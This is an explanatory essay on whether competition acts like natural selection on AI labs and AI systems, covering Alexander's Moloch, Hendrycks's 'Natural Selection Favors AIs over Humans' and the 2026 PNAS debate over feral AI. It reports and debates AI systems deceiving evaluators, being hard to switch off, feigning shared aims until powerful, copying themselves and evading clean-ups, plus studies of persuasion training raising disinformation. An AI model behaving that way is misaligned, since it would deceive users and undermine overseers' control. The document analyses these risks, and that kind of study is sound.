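# Competition as natural selection among AI labs, states and AI systems

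## How competition produces outcomes that no competitor wants

Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that competition acts on AI much as natural selection acts on living things. The competitors may be the companies that build AI systems, the states that want the technology, or the AI systems themselves. These writers argue that whatever wins the competition spreads, and that it may be something nobody involved wanted, such as rushed safety testing or a system that deceives its users. If they are right, good intentions inside each company will not be enough to prevent a bad result, because the companies with good intentions may lose.

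Competition can select an outcome that nobody chose. Antibiotic resistance is a clear example from biology. No bacterium decides to become resistant, but the drug kills the susceptible cells while the resistant ones keep dividing, and eventually most of the population is resistant. Companies and governments are less clear-cut because the people who run them make decisions and can partly foresee the results. A bad outcome in an industry may come from selection or from many people each responding sensibly to their incentives, and the two can look identical from outside.

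### When selection occurs

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. Members of a population differ in some trait, offspring resemble their parents in that trait more than they resemble the rest of the population, and members with different versions of the trait leave different numbers of offspring. Wherever all three hold, the make-up of the population changes, whether or not anyone intends it. The conditions don't mention genes, so Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, could later apply them to AI systems. Outside biology, "offspring" has to be read loosely. The fitness of a business practice or a piece of software is how much it spreads, whether people copy it, imitate it, buy it or keep using it.

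The size of the change follows from an equation that George Price, a population geneticist, published in the same year. In its simplest form:

change in average trait = cov(fitness, trait) / average fitness

The covariance, cov, measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. If members with more of the trait tend to spread more, the covariance is positive and the average goes up. If the trait makes no difference to fitness, the covariance is zero and the average stays the same. This short form assumes that offspring inherit the trait unaltered. Price's full equation adds a second term for changes to the trait between parent and offspring, which can be large when the things that reproduce are products that engineers redesign between versions. The equation only describes how the average changes, so using it to forecast requires a measured or assumed covariance.

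### Alexander's multipolar traps

Much of the discussion about competition in AI goes back to Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex that is mostly about other things. Alexander asks why arrangements that everybody hates persist. He takes Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and uses the name for systems that nobody controls.

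He asks the reader to imagine a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks a rule, speaks against it or fails to enforce it. Every citizen hates the rules but obeys them because they expect the others to enforce them. They would all be better off if they stopped together, but no one can safely stop first.

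Alexander calls such situations multipolar traps. Each competitor gains by giving up something they all value, so they all end up without it. He adds ten cases from real life and four milder ones, including arms races, cancer, and the tax breaks that local governments offer to lure businesses. In the general form he gives, competitors for X get a chance to sacrifice another value for more of X. He writes, "Those who take it prosper. Those who don't take it die out." Eventually everyone has about the same relative position as before but is worse off in absolute terms, and the process repeats when the next chance arises.

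One of his examples works this way. A few rats land on an island full of food and spend their days eating, lounging and making art. They multiply until food runs short, and then the rats that do nothing but compete and consume outlast the artists. This happens even if no rat wants it or notices it. The country with the electric shocks is different because each citizen's expectations of the others are enough to keep its rules in place, even if no citizen outbreeds or outlasts another.

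Most of the world is not yet like the island, and Alexander gives four reasons. Resources are plentiful enough for people to use some of them on things that do not help them compete. Physical limits can make ruthlessness a bad strategy, as when a slave owner who works people to death loses their labour. Many competitions reward satisfying human wants, which he calls utility maximisation. For example, companies have to please customers and politicians have to please voters. People also coordinate through governments, guilds, friendships and codes of conduct, which deter them from breaking ranks.

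He expects technology to weaken these restraints. A coffee plantation, for example, has to keep customers happy enough to buy and workers happy enough to stay. If a new pesticide raises the yield but makes customers ill without their knowing why, growers who use it will outcompete those who don't. If a robot can pick the beans, growers no longer need to keep workers happy. Stimulants and satellite tracking would let a slaveholder work slaves beyond the limits that exhaustion once set. Digital minds that can copy themselves would use up any surplus, as the rats did. He has the most hope for coordination, since technology may strengthen it, but he also foresees untraceable markets that no government can shut down. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could overpower everyone who tried to coordinate against it.

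A country that isolates itself and puts human values ahead of competition still has rivals abroad. Alexander argues that only a power with no rivals can escape competition. Drawing on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he thinks such a power will emerge once machines can design machines smarter than themselves. He therefore hopes for an aligned superintelligence, one whose aims match human values, which he calls a "Gardener". He acknowledges that central control is also dangerous, and gives Stalin as an example. But he thinks the alternatives are a superintelligence that pursues something worthless, or a contest among copied minds that give up art, love and finally consciousness to stay ahead.

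### Two routes to a polluted lake

A case with numbers makes it easiest to see whether any of this is natural selection. Alexander's fish-farm example comes from his older Slate Star Codex piece, the *Non-Libertarian FAQ* (reposted in 2017). A thousand identical farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if all of them pollute, none makes a profit. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month. If every farm uses one, each earns $700.

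Then an owner named Steve turns his filter off. He earns $999, and everyone else earns $699. Other owners see this and do the same. Once four hundred have turned their filters off, Steve earns $600, less than he made when everybody filtered, and the farms that still filter earn $300. When all thousand have turned their filters off, every farm is back to earning nothing.

An owner earns more by switching off his filter, however many others have already done so. With *n* unfiltered farms on the lake, an unfiltered farm earns 1,000 − *n* dollars and a filtered one earns 700 − *n*. An owner who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, so he gains $299, while the other 999 farms lose $1 each. He can calculate this before anyone has tried it, and no farm in the story has to grow, shrink or close.

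Suppose that no owner ever changes policy. Half the farms always filter, out of habit or conviction, and half never do. The unfiltered farms each earn $500 a month and the filtered ones $200. Owners put their profits into new ponds, and each farm's capacity next season is proportional to its profit. The unfiltered share of the lake's capacity rises from 50% to 500/700, or about 71%. The Price equation gives the same answer. If an unfiltered farm scores 1, a filtered farm scores 0, and profit stands for fitness, the covariance between score and fitness is 75 and average fitness is 350, so the average score rises by 75/350, or about 0.21. If the lake's total capacity still equals that of a thousand original farms, ponds equal to one original farm now earn about $286 a month if unfiltered and lose $14 if filtered. A season later the filtered farms are gone, and the unfiltered farms earn nothing.

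Only the second story is selection, because the farms in it have different policies, keep them as they expand, and expand faster or slower depending on the policy. In the first story, the farms change because their owners see a gain and take it, which is strategic choice.

If owners switched, the records would show the same farms with the same shares of the lake but new policies, whereas selection would have changed the shares and left the policies as they were. Someone who knows only that most of the lake is unfiltered cannot tell which happened. A cap on farm size would stop selection but would not keep owners from switching. Owners with a conscience could refuse to switch, but under selection their farms would shrink. A fine of a little over $300 a month for every unfiltered farm would work against both processes.

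Real industries mix strategic choice with selection, and imitation is hard to classify as either. If owners copy the richest farm on the lake without working out why it is rich, its practices spread. This is a kind of selection among practices, even though no farm grows. When two AI labs or two states each cut safety testing because they expect the other to do so, they are making a strategic choice.

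### What unselfishness and slack can change

In Nintil's *slaying alexanders moloch*, the blogger Artir thinks most of the essay's argument fails if people are assumed to be 95% selfish instead of 100%. In the country with the electric shocks, someone would say over a family dinner that the rules are nonsense. The relatives would be supposed to kill the speaker, but they wouldn't, because they are family. Agreement would then spread from household to household until the system collapsed. Artir makes a similar point about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. People, including real prisoners, cooperate in it more than the theory predicts, and most dealings in life repeat, which rewards cooperation. Companies can also escape a ruinous fight by merging, as PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com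 did in 2000.

Taken literally, 5% unselfishness is not enough to save the lake. An owner who counts each dollar that other farms lose as five cents of his own puts the harm from his waste at about $50 a month, but he gains $299 by polluting. He would have to count each dollar as about thirty cents before he had reason to stop. Unselfishness does more when it leads people to enforce rules. Owners who care a little about their neighbours may be willing to report a polluter and collect a fine, and the fine gives even an owner who cares about nobody a reason not to pollute. The history of fishing also suggests that enforcement works better than concern alone. Slate Star Codex cites the northern cod fishery off Canada, which collapsed despite environmentalists' warnings and the fishermen's own worries, because anyone who fished less would have left more for competitors. Fisheries with government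 quotas have done much better.

The reply is weaker against selection, because farms with kindly owners still earn $300 less than their neighbours and still lose ground. Artir answers that markets differ from evolution because people look ahead and learn from one another at once, while evolution could do nothing about an approaching meteorite. That is a good reason to expect choice to explain more than selection wherever people are in charge, but it does not help where nobody is deciding. Artir removes cancer from Alexander's list because cells are not agents with incentives, and adds that a cell which understood its position would stay healthy, since it dies with the body. But tumour cells divide faster whether or not they understand anything, and cancer is among the clearest examples on the list of selection without choice. On AI, Artir concedes that the worry holds if superintelligence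 goes wrong or if copied minds compete without limit, but regards those as different problems from the polluted lake.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2019), in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, disputes how intense the competition is. The gloomy conclusion requires something close to perfect competition, a market with many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry and complete information. In such a market the price falls to the cost of producing one more unit, and a firm has nothing left to spend on anything else. Real competitors nearly always have some slack. Mowshowitz checks Alexander's examples and finds that coffee does not regularly contain poison, that most military budgets stay at a reasonable share of the economy, and that local governments often pass rules that businesses dislike. On the lake, a farm with a better site, or with customers who pay extra for clean fish, could run its filter for years.

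The list is impressionistic and has no figures behind it, but it is hard to deny that most of these traps have not closed. That is less reassuring over long periods, because slack makes the covariance in the Price equation small but not zero. A variant that grows 1% faster per round than its rival goes from half of the population to 73% in a hundred rounds, provided that the advantage lasts that long and nothing counteracts it. Mowshowitz limits his own claim similarly, writing that saying "not today" to the trap will not work against artificial general intelligence or any other very strong optimiser.

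### Language models that compete for an audience

Both replies are about people, but El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when the competitor is a language model in *Moloch's Bargain*, whose title alludes to Alexander's essay. Two small models whose weights anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. The model wrote two versions for each product, candidate or article. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then played twenty readers, each with a different persona, who commented on both versions and picked one.

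El and Zou then trained the model only on whichever of the two versions most readers preferred. In a second method, text feedback, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. Afterwards, GPT-4o checked messages about new products, candidates and articles for several kinds of harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, in percentage points above 50%.

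| Task | Model | Gain in win rate | Harm measured | Share of messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% |
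| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric in the election statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the social media posts also rose for both models. All this happened even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. Another raised a bombing's death toll from "at least 78" in the news report to 80. The gain in persuasion carried over to real people in the only case El and Zou tested. Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

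The word "bargain" fits some of these rows better than others. Qwen's posts won far more attention and contained almost three times as much disinformation. But its sales pitches became 40% more likely to misrepresent the product and were hardly more successful, so honesty was hardly traded for success there, and the fine-tuning may simply have made the model less accurate. Llama's posts won more readers with less disinformation than before. The paper's abstract makes the pattern look more consistent than it is, because it pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% rise in disinformation that came from Qwen under the other training method. Most of the absolute changes are also only a percentage point or two.

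Even the clearest rows show optimisation under competition, not selection among lineages. Readers chose between two messages from the same model, and the training altered that model. The training included one round of something like selection, since the messages varied and only the winners survived, by a criterion the experimenters had set. But no model gained or lost users, and none left more copies than another. An experiment on selection among lineages would need several models that behave differently, customers whose choices decide which models stay in use, and a next generation built from the survivors.

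## Hendrycks's argument that natural selection favours AIs over humans

The AI industry already has most of what natural selection requires: rival models, customers who choose among them, and new versions that engineers build from the successful ones. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that under these conditions the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. He wrote the paper for general readers, and it contains no formal model or experiment.

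The argument has two premises. The first is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens people's efforts to steer that development. The second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, it won't be enough for some developers to build altruistic AIs, because others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

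### How AI systems could meet the conditions for selection

Hendrycks goes through Lewontin's conditions in turn. He argues that AI systems will vary because armies, companies and private users want different things and will adapt models to suit themselves. Some will also impose weaker constraints than others. One company might tell its AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) never to break the law, while a less scrupulous company tells its agent not to get caught breaking it.

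Traits can persist without literal reproduction. Engineers modify an old model to make a new one, and AIs can imitate other AIs. Even when a company trains a model from scratch, it reuses architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. Hendrycks thinks traits can persist through fast progress too, as long as each version resembles the one just before it. But his appendix states the conditions for natural selection for one trait at a time, which makes them harder to meet. A new model may keep its predecessor's skill at programming but lose its habit of flattering people, so deceptiveness, for example, would have to survive retraining by engineers who are trying to remove it.

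Hendrycks expects four traits to spread because they make AIs fitter. Useful AIs will win customers, and so will AIs that only seem useful. Human trainers can reward only what they believe to be true, so a model may learn to repeat their mistakes. An AI that is hard to switch off, perhaps because a business depends on it, will outlast one that is easy to remove. An AI that gains influence and resources can use them to do its job better and become more widely adopted.

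An AI spreads as a design, and a design can spread widely even if users routinely shut down individual copies. Hendrycks is therefore wrong to say that an AI which does not preserve itself is less likely to spread "by definition". Some customers may even prefer software that they can easily get rid of, so whether being hard to switch off is an advantage depends on the buyers.

A population can also meet the conditions for natural selection without selection being the dominant influence on it. Hendrycks's own examples of things that evolve include web browsers, musical genres and car designs. He expects selection on AIs to be intense if they adapt quickly, if there are many different ones, or if companies or states compete hard. He imagines millions or billions of AI generations within a human lifetime. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, put today's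 cycle of training and deployment at three months to a year, which gives 25 to 120 AI generations for each human one. At that pace, a variant with a 1% growth advantage would need 25 to 100 years to complete the hundred rounds that take it from half of the population to 73%.

### Two meanings of "selfish"

Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads one's own information, often at others' expense, with or without any intent. For example, male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, because the mother will then mate again sooner. No lion intends to spread its genes, but a gene for kindness to all cubs would lose ground to the genes of the killers. Hendrycks applies the word "selfish" to very different kinds of AI systems.

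Hendrycks writes that an AI that automates a job and leaves people out of work is often selfish, even if it has no idea what a human is. The design spreads because employers buy it, even though it harms workers. A power loom is selfish in the same sense. Using the word this way is harmless as long as no one infers from it that the machine will resist being shut down.

Hendrycks also counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build better-performing AIs that happen to be harder to interpret, since people then lose oversight. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats the example. The example barely fits the definition, because the engineers are selecting for performance, and opacity is a correlated trait, which changes only because it is linked to the trait being selected. The opacity need not help anything spread, and the engineers may retire the AI that helped them.

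Another of his examples is an AI that pretends to share its developers' aims until it is powerful enough to pursue its own. This AI is selfish in the everyday sense, because it has aims and puts them ahead of everyone else's.

The evidence for the premise comes from cases like the lions, where "selfish" describes what spreads, but the conclusion is about motives. Hendrycks writes that selfish AIs "will have no motivation to cooperate with humans". The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), show how much the two meanings can differ. In the language of selfish genes, which the biologist Richard Dawkins made popular, a cocker spaniel's genes manipulate breeders into copying them by producing floppy ears and soft fur, yet the dog itself may be entirely meek. Breeders have selected many dogs for obedience and often kill those that attack people, so the genes that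 spread best are the ones that make gentle animals. Hendrycks draws the same distinction in his appendix, where he explains that a worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is an altruist as an individual but selfish as a carrier of information, because its relatives in the hive share that information. He doesn't apply the distinction to future AIs.

Hendrycks could reply that motives do not matter, since an AI without them can still put people out of work or make them dependent on it. That is true, but he would then need to show, trait by trait, that what helps an AI spread also harms people. He cannot use the Price equation to show this, because it relates a trait to fitness and contains no term for human welfare.

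Boudry and Friederich also find Hendrycks's appeal to deception close to circular. An AI that hides selfish aims from its trainers must already have them, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. Hendrycks writes that in a large population, the few AIs able to deceive are less likely to be switched off, so the trait becomes more common. This explains how deception could spread, but not how it first arises. *Evolving Deception* (2026) offers some evidence on that question. In 50 scenarios, language-model agents competed and revised their own strategies, and they drifted towards deception even where honest strategies remained viable. The deceptive strategies also carried over between tasks better than honest ones. These agents were trying to win, and nothing suggests that they needed any concern for their own survival. Deception can therefore arise without selfishness in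 the everyday sense. This weakens the charge of circularity, but it also means that a deceptive AI need not want to survive.

### Reciprocity, kinship and moral reasoning

Altruism does evolve in nature, so Hendrycks asks whether the mechanisms that produce it would also protect people from AIs. He thinks most would fail and some would make matters worse.

Under Hamilton's rule, kin selection favours helping a relative when relatedness multiplied by the benefit to the relative exceeds the cost to the helper. Hendrycks states the rule backwards, requiring the ratio of cost to benefit to be greater than relatedness when it should be smaller. The error doesn't affect his conclusion that the rule gives AIs no reason to help people and some reason to favour one another, since people are more closely related to cows than to any AI. He adds that group selection would also make AIs loyal to other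 AIs.

Hendrycks argues that moral reasoning by very intelligent AIs would protect people only if three things were all true: reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans when AIs apply them, and AIs act on them. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance of all three would be about 51%. He also doubts that the best-known moral theories would be safe for AIs to follow. An AI that aimed to maximise total pleasure might replace humans with digital minds that use less space and energy. One that followed Kant would refuse to lie to people or kill them, but might not care whether they flourished.

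His argument against relying on reciprocity is weaker. Direct reciprocity means helping someone who is likely to return the favour, and indirect reciprocity means helping in order to earn a good reputation. Both work only while the other side has something to offer. Hendrycks thinks that AIs far more capable than people would gain little from cooperating with them, just as people rarely cooperate with ravens. But people don't depend on ravens, whereas an AI that outperforms people at everything may still depend on them for electricity, chips and money. Its spread may then depend on whether people think it deserves these things.

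Lo and Zhao's model tests this idea. Copies of an AI lineage either spend some of their resources on a service to humans, which Lo and Zhao call alignment, or spend everything on replication. Now and then a shock, such as a fault in shared software, hits the whole lineage at once, and people can restore the copies that have served them. Alignment then works like insurance. If people give help only after shocks, the share of aligned behaviour that selection favours is

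aligned share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)h/(2s − 1)

or zero if the result is negative, and one if it exceeds one. Here *p* is the chance of a shock in each generation and *c* is the fraction of its resources that a copy gives up by serving humans. Accuracy, *s*, is the chance that people restore an aligned copy; they restore a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. The lineage's capacity to restore itself, relative to what humans provide, is *h*.

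Suppose that shocks come in 2% of generations and alignment reduces fitness by 10%. If people never make mistakes and the lineage cannot repair itself, selection favours alignment 20% of the time. At 90% accuracy the figure falls to about 8%, and below roughly 86% it is zero. Even with perfect accuracy, it is zero once the lineage can do about a fifth as much repair as humans can.

Rewarding aligned copies in normal times works better. Selection favours full alignment if people give these rewards accurately and generously enough to cover the cost. At 90% accuracy and the same 10% cost, a reward equal to 12.5% of a copy's normal output is enough. Lo and Zhao note that this resembles Hamilton's rule, with 2*s* − 1 in the place of relatedness. People's ability to tell helpful AIs from unhelpful ones can therefore make up for their lack of kinship with them.

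This protection can wear away. Lineages may devote resources to repairing themselves, or grow so numerous that each gets too little human help for it to matter. People may also stop trying to tell AIs apart, since everyone gains from aligned AIs but the effort falls only on those who do the checking. So Hendrycks may be right about the long run. His reason is that AIs will be much more capable than people, but in the model the outcome depends on whether AIs still need people and whether people can judge them accurately, not on that gap in capability. No one has measured either factor well enough to put real numbers into the formula, so the ones above are only illustrations.

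### A population instead of a single optimiser

In older accounts of AI risk, a flaw in training often gives one system in a leading lab the wrong goal. The system becomes far more capable than people and pursues that goal to the extreme. In the standard illustration, an AI takes over the world to make paperclips. Hendrycks thinks such an AI would do badly among rivals without its obsession. He expects many AIs to displace people gradually, like an invasive species. Aligning one AI with one person would not prevent this, because malicious users would still have their own AIs and even well-meaning agents can produce bad results together.

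Hendrycks claims that Lewontin's conditions make AI risk a question of degree rather than speculation. That is too strong, since car designs also meet the conditions. He says cars are different because they are not agents. But then much of the danger comes from agency, and his account of agency borrows from the accounts he wants to replace. In his scenario, many AIs come to preserve themselves because they cannot achieve their goals if they stop functioning. Earlier writers called this instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an agent reason to keep operating and gather resources. It would apply even to a single AI that had never competed with anything.

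Hendrycks proposes three kinds of remedy. The first is better objectives, which would reward AIs for what people really want, perhaps by having them simulate a parliament of delegates for different moral theories. The second is internal safety, which includes tools for inspecting a network's workings and an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks immoral actions. The third is institutions, including regulation like that of aviation, international agreements, and a "Leviathan", a coalition of AIs and humans that restrains any AI trying to seize power. Hendrycks expects each measure to have flaws and hopes that using several together will compensate for them. He also advises against giving AIs rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to influence which AIs spread.

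### Cowen's request for a model

In the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks had not built a model, since biology and economics both have many. Cowen wanted the model to reflect that people will reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days, and that few people want a ruthless assistant. He also wanted it to include principal-agent contracts, which tie an agent's reward to its results when its employer can't watch everything it does. If AIs shirked completely, he argued, people would stop investing in them. Cowen also asked how secure an argument should be before its author publicly gives a probability of doom above 80%, as Hendrycks had.

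Cowen is a little unfair about human choice, since usefulness comes first on Hendrycks's list of traits that spread. But the paper has no way to weigh usefulness against the other traits, which a model would provide.

What pleases people also matters. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes Cowen's side and argues that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive, even sycophantic, rather than selfish. But Hendrycks already lists sycophancy as a way of seeming useful. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), however, participants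 slightly disliked a chatbot that was more sycophantic than an ordinary one. The results are compatible if people enjoy some flattery and companies already supply about as much as people want. In that case human choice favours a moderately flattering AI over both the ruthless agent Hendrycks fears and the most useful AI.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) presents a model that includes human choice but not contracts. It represents all possible programs as a tree. Each program proposes successors with fixed probabilities, and the process never returns to an earlier program, because redesign changes much more than a DNA mutation does. People cannot control what a program proposes, but they decide how much computing power its successors receive, and that allocation is the program's fitness.

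A program's long-run success depends on its descendants. Suppose one program immediately doubles its share of computing power but designs successors that only hold steady. A rival holds steady at first, but all its successors grow by 10% per generation. The rival's line is larger by the ninth generation. Harris calls a line's long-run growth factor its lineage exponent. Lines with a lower exponent than the best one shrink to a negligible share of the population.

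Fitness does not have to rise. If each program designs just one successor, and each successor is worse than the last, there is nothing to select among and fitness can fall towards zero. To rule this out, Harris assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has a fixed minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which then produces only identical copies. Good designs are then never lost, and nearly the whole population ends up close to the highest fitness it can reach. Without the upper limit, very poor programs can keep reappearing in large numbers.

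High fitness is good for people only if it goes with usefulness. Harris therefore splits fitness into a part that comes from capability and a part that comes from deceiving human evaluators. The two parts add together, and programs pass them on independently. Under the locking assumption, the population then reaches the maximum of both. If the most capable design earns 8 units of computing power and the most effective deception earns 2, only a program with both earns 10, and programs like it take over the population. Harris concludes that it would be safer to allocate computing power by automated tests than by human judgement, because AIs would gain nothing by fooling people, although they could still exploit flaws in the tests.

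This supports Hendrycks's claim that AIs can spread by seeming useful as well as by being useful, even while people decide which AIs get resources. But Harris assumes that deception gains programs computing power. If evaluators caught it often enough for deceptive programs to lose computing power, the same theorem would imply that honesty spreads. The model also leaves out communication and strategic interaction among AIs, and people always control the computing power. It therefore doesn't support Hendrycks's more alarming predictions, that AIs will become hard to switch off and gain power for themselves.

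## Breeding and uncontrolled evolution of AI systems

Dog breeding meets all three of Lewontin's conditions, since puppies differ in temperament, take after their parents, and have more offspring if people like them. Yet it has made many breeds gentler. Boudry and Friederich conclude that the three conditions alone are not enough to predict selfish AI. The prediction also depends on who or what decides which variants reproduce.

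Critics accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. To show that AI systems will evolve, he uses a broad meaning that includes breeding. But when he predicts that they will become selfish, he relies on what happens in the wild, where nobody chooses which animals reproduce.

Biologists usually count a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats barely qualify, since most choose their own mates. Animals that escape and breed on their own have gone feral. AI systems are domesticated by this standard, because companies decide which models to build, release and retire. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing with other models. Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. An army could breed them to kill, as people have bred some dogs to fight.

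### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. A process can meet the minimal conditions and still differ from the textbook cases along several dimensions. Most computer viruses, for example, copy themselves but never mutate. Boudry and Friederich use this framework to argue that AI development is only marginally Darwinian. The table compares AI development with two familiar cases on the most relevant dimensions.

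| Dimension | Bacteria exposed to an antibiotic | Dog breeding | AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation | Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Mostly changes that engineers design |
| Inheritance | From the parent cell, plus some genes from other bacteria | From two parents | From earlier models and from competitors' methods |
| Size of steps | Mostly small | Mostly small | Small updates and complete redesigns |
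| Control of reproduction | Nobody | Breeders | Companies, and anyone who can download a model |
| Foresight of the selector | None | Breeders know what they want | Developers know what they want and can partly predict how to get it |

Horizontal transmission, the passing of traits between contemporaries, mixes lineages and makes it harder for one to win at the expense of the rest. But bacteria also exchange genes, including genes for antibiotic resistance, so a less Darwinian process isn't necessarily a safer one. Large changes between versions can also reduce or increase risk, because a redesign can remove a trait that built up over several versions or introduce one that no earlier version had.

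Boudry and Friederich give the most weight to foresight, arguing that even if variation is random, the result depends on what the selector is looking for. They agree that engineers largely cannot see how large models work inside, and that this is an important safety difference between AI and other technologies. But they deny that it makes selection blind in the way that favours selfishness, since breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing about genes, even if they sometimes produced harmful crops such as poisonous potatoes. Crops cannot deceive breeders, however, and Boudry and Friederich accept that an AI which understood how people were selecting it might hide its aims. They reply that this would be Darwinian only if selfishness built up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. Their reply limits what natural selection can explain, but deception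 that arose within a single training run would be just as dangerous.

### Breeders under competitive pressure

Hendrycks anticipated the objection in his appendix. He sees little use in separating artificial from natural selection, because the people selecting AI systems are under competitive pressure themselves. A company picks the model that will keep it competitive, even if its staff might prefer another. The company may also be unable to withdraw a model once customers depend on it. Hendrycks therefore thinks that nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection.

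Hendrycks is right that breeders can have little freedom, since someone who sells puppies for a living has to breed dogs that people will buy. But if buyers want gentle dogs, competition among breeders makes dogs gentler. Competition among airlines has likewise been compatible with safer flying. Hendrycks still needs to show that the AIs that win customers are harmful and that neither customers nor regulators will notice in time, because calling this competition natural selection does not establish either point.

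### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published *Evolvable AI*, a warning from two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher about AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which the environment determines selection without human control. The first corresponds to domestication and the second to going feral. One of their examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasitic programs evolved there although nobody had selected for them.

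Unlike Hendrycks, they do not say that AI systems already evolve this way. They argue that breeding gives people less control than it seems to. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes their objection that he and Friederich assume central control over copying. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may then select for engagement, and a criminal for skill at attacking computers.

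They also argue that farmers bred animals for traits that did not help them escape, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that this ability could also make a system better at deceiving people and evading control. Müller and his co-authors add that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will favour whatever can get around it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

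An AI variant that survives clean-ups better than ordinary copies could quickly become dominant. Suppose each clean-up removes 99% of ordinary copies but only half the copies of the variant, and the survivors then multiply back to the original number. A variant that starts as one in 10,000 copies would make up about 93% of the population after three rounds. The paper therefore calls for centralised and complete human control over AI reproduction.

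Boudry replied in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, published in Quillette in May 2026, and PNAS carried a condensed version in July. He argues that selection by many people is still breeding, even when they have no common plan, as with the thousands who produced the crops and dogs of the Middle Ages. Those people had different tastes and bred their animals for different traits, so having many selectors should make it less likely that AIs all converge on one selfish type. In his view, a criminal who adapts a model for cyberattacks is also breeding it, and the harm comes from the criminal's aims.

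Boudry is right about the classification, but the practical worry remains because a company cannot keep a trait out of the population if other people can put it back. It also does not help much that most breeds are harmless if one harmful breed can spread on its own.

Boudry points out that chess programs now far surpass every human player and are no harder to control. This is good evidence that ability does not create a wish to escape. But chess programs can only play chess, whereas a model that can write software and persuade people already has skills it could use to escape if its training or a user gave it a reason to. Boudry also cites the observation that newer models score better on alignment tests, which suggests that companies can select for ability and obedience together. It is harder to know how far the two go together outside the tests.

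The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that improves its own programming ability. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model rewrite the agent's code, and tests the new version. An agent that becomes better at coding can also become better at rewriting itself. Müller and his co-authors see this as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry calls it breeding, because people chose the tests, which include fixing bugs in real software, and the scores largely determine which agents produce successors. Both descriptions are accurate, because the system generates its own variation while people still control the selection. It would come much closer to an ecosystem if its agents could obtain computing power and copy themselves regardless of their test scores.

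In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) invoke the precautionary principle to argue that governments should not wait for certainty before acting if the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society. People will have to judge increasingly complex AIs by their outward behaviour, they argue, and such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. For example, a model that fails disastrously once in a million tasks has about a 90% chance of passing 100,000 tests. They note that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, but acknowledge that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

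Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that the precautionary principle ignores the harm of doing without a technology. He blames opposition to Golden Rice, a genetically modified crop, for tens of thousands of cases of blindness and stunted growth from vitamin A deficiency. But he accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may be an exception, and he too would ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. On testing, he replies that breeders have always judged animals by outward behaviour. That worked partly because one vicious dog can do only limited damage, whereas a company may run millions of copies of a model, all with the same flaws.

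### What selection acts on

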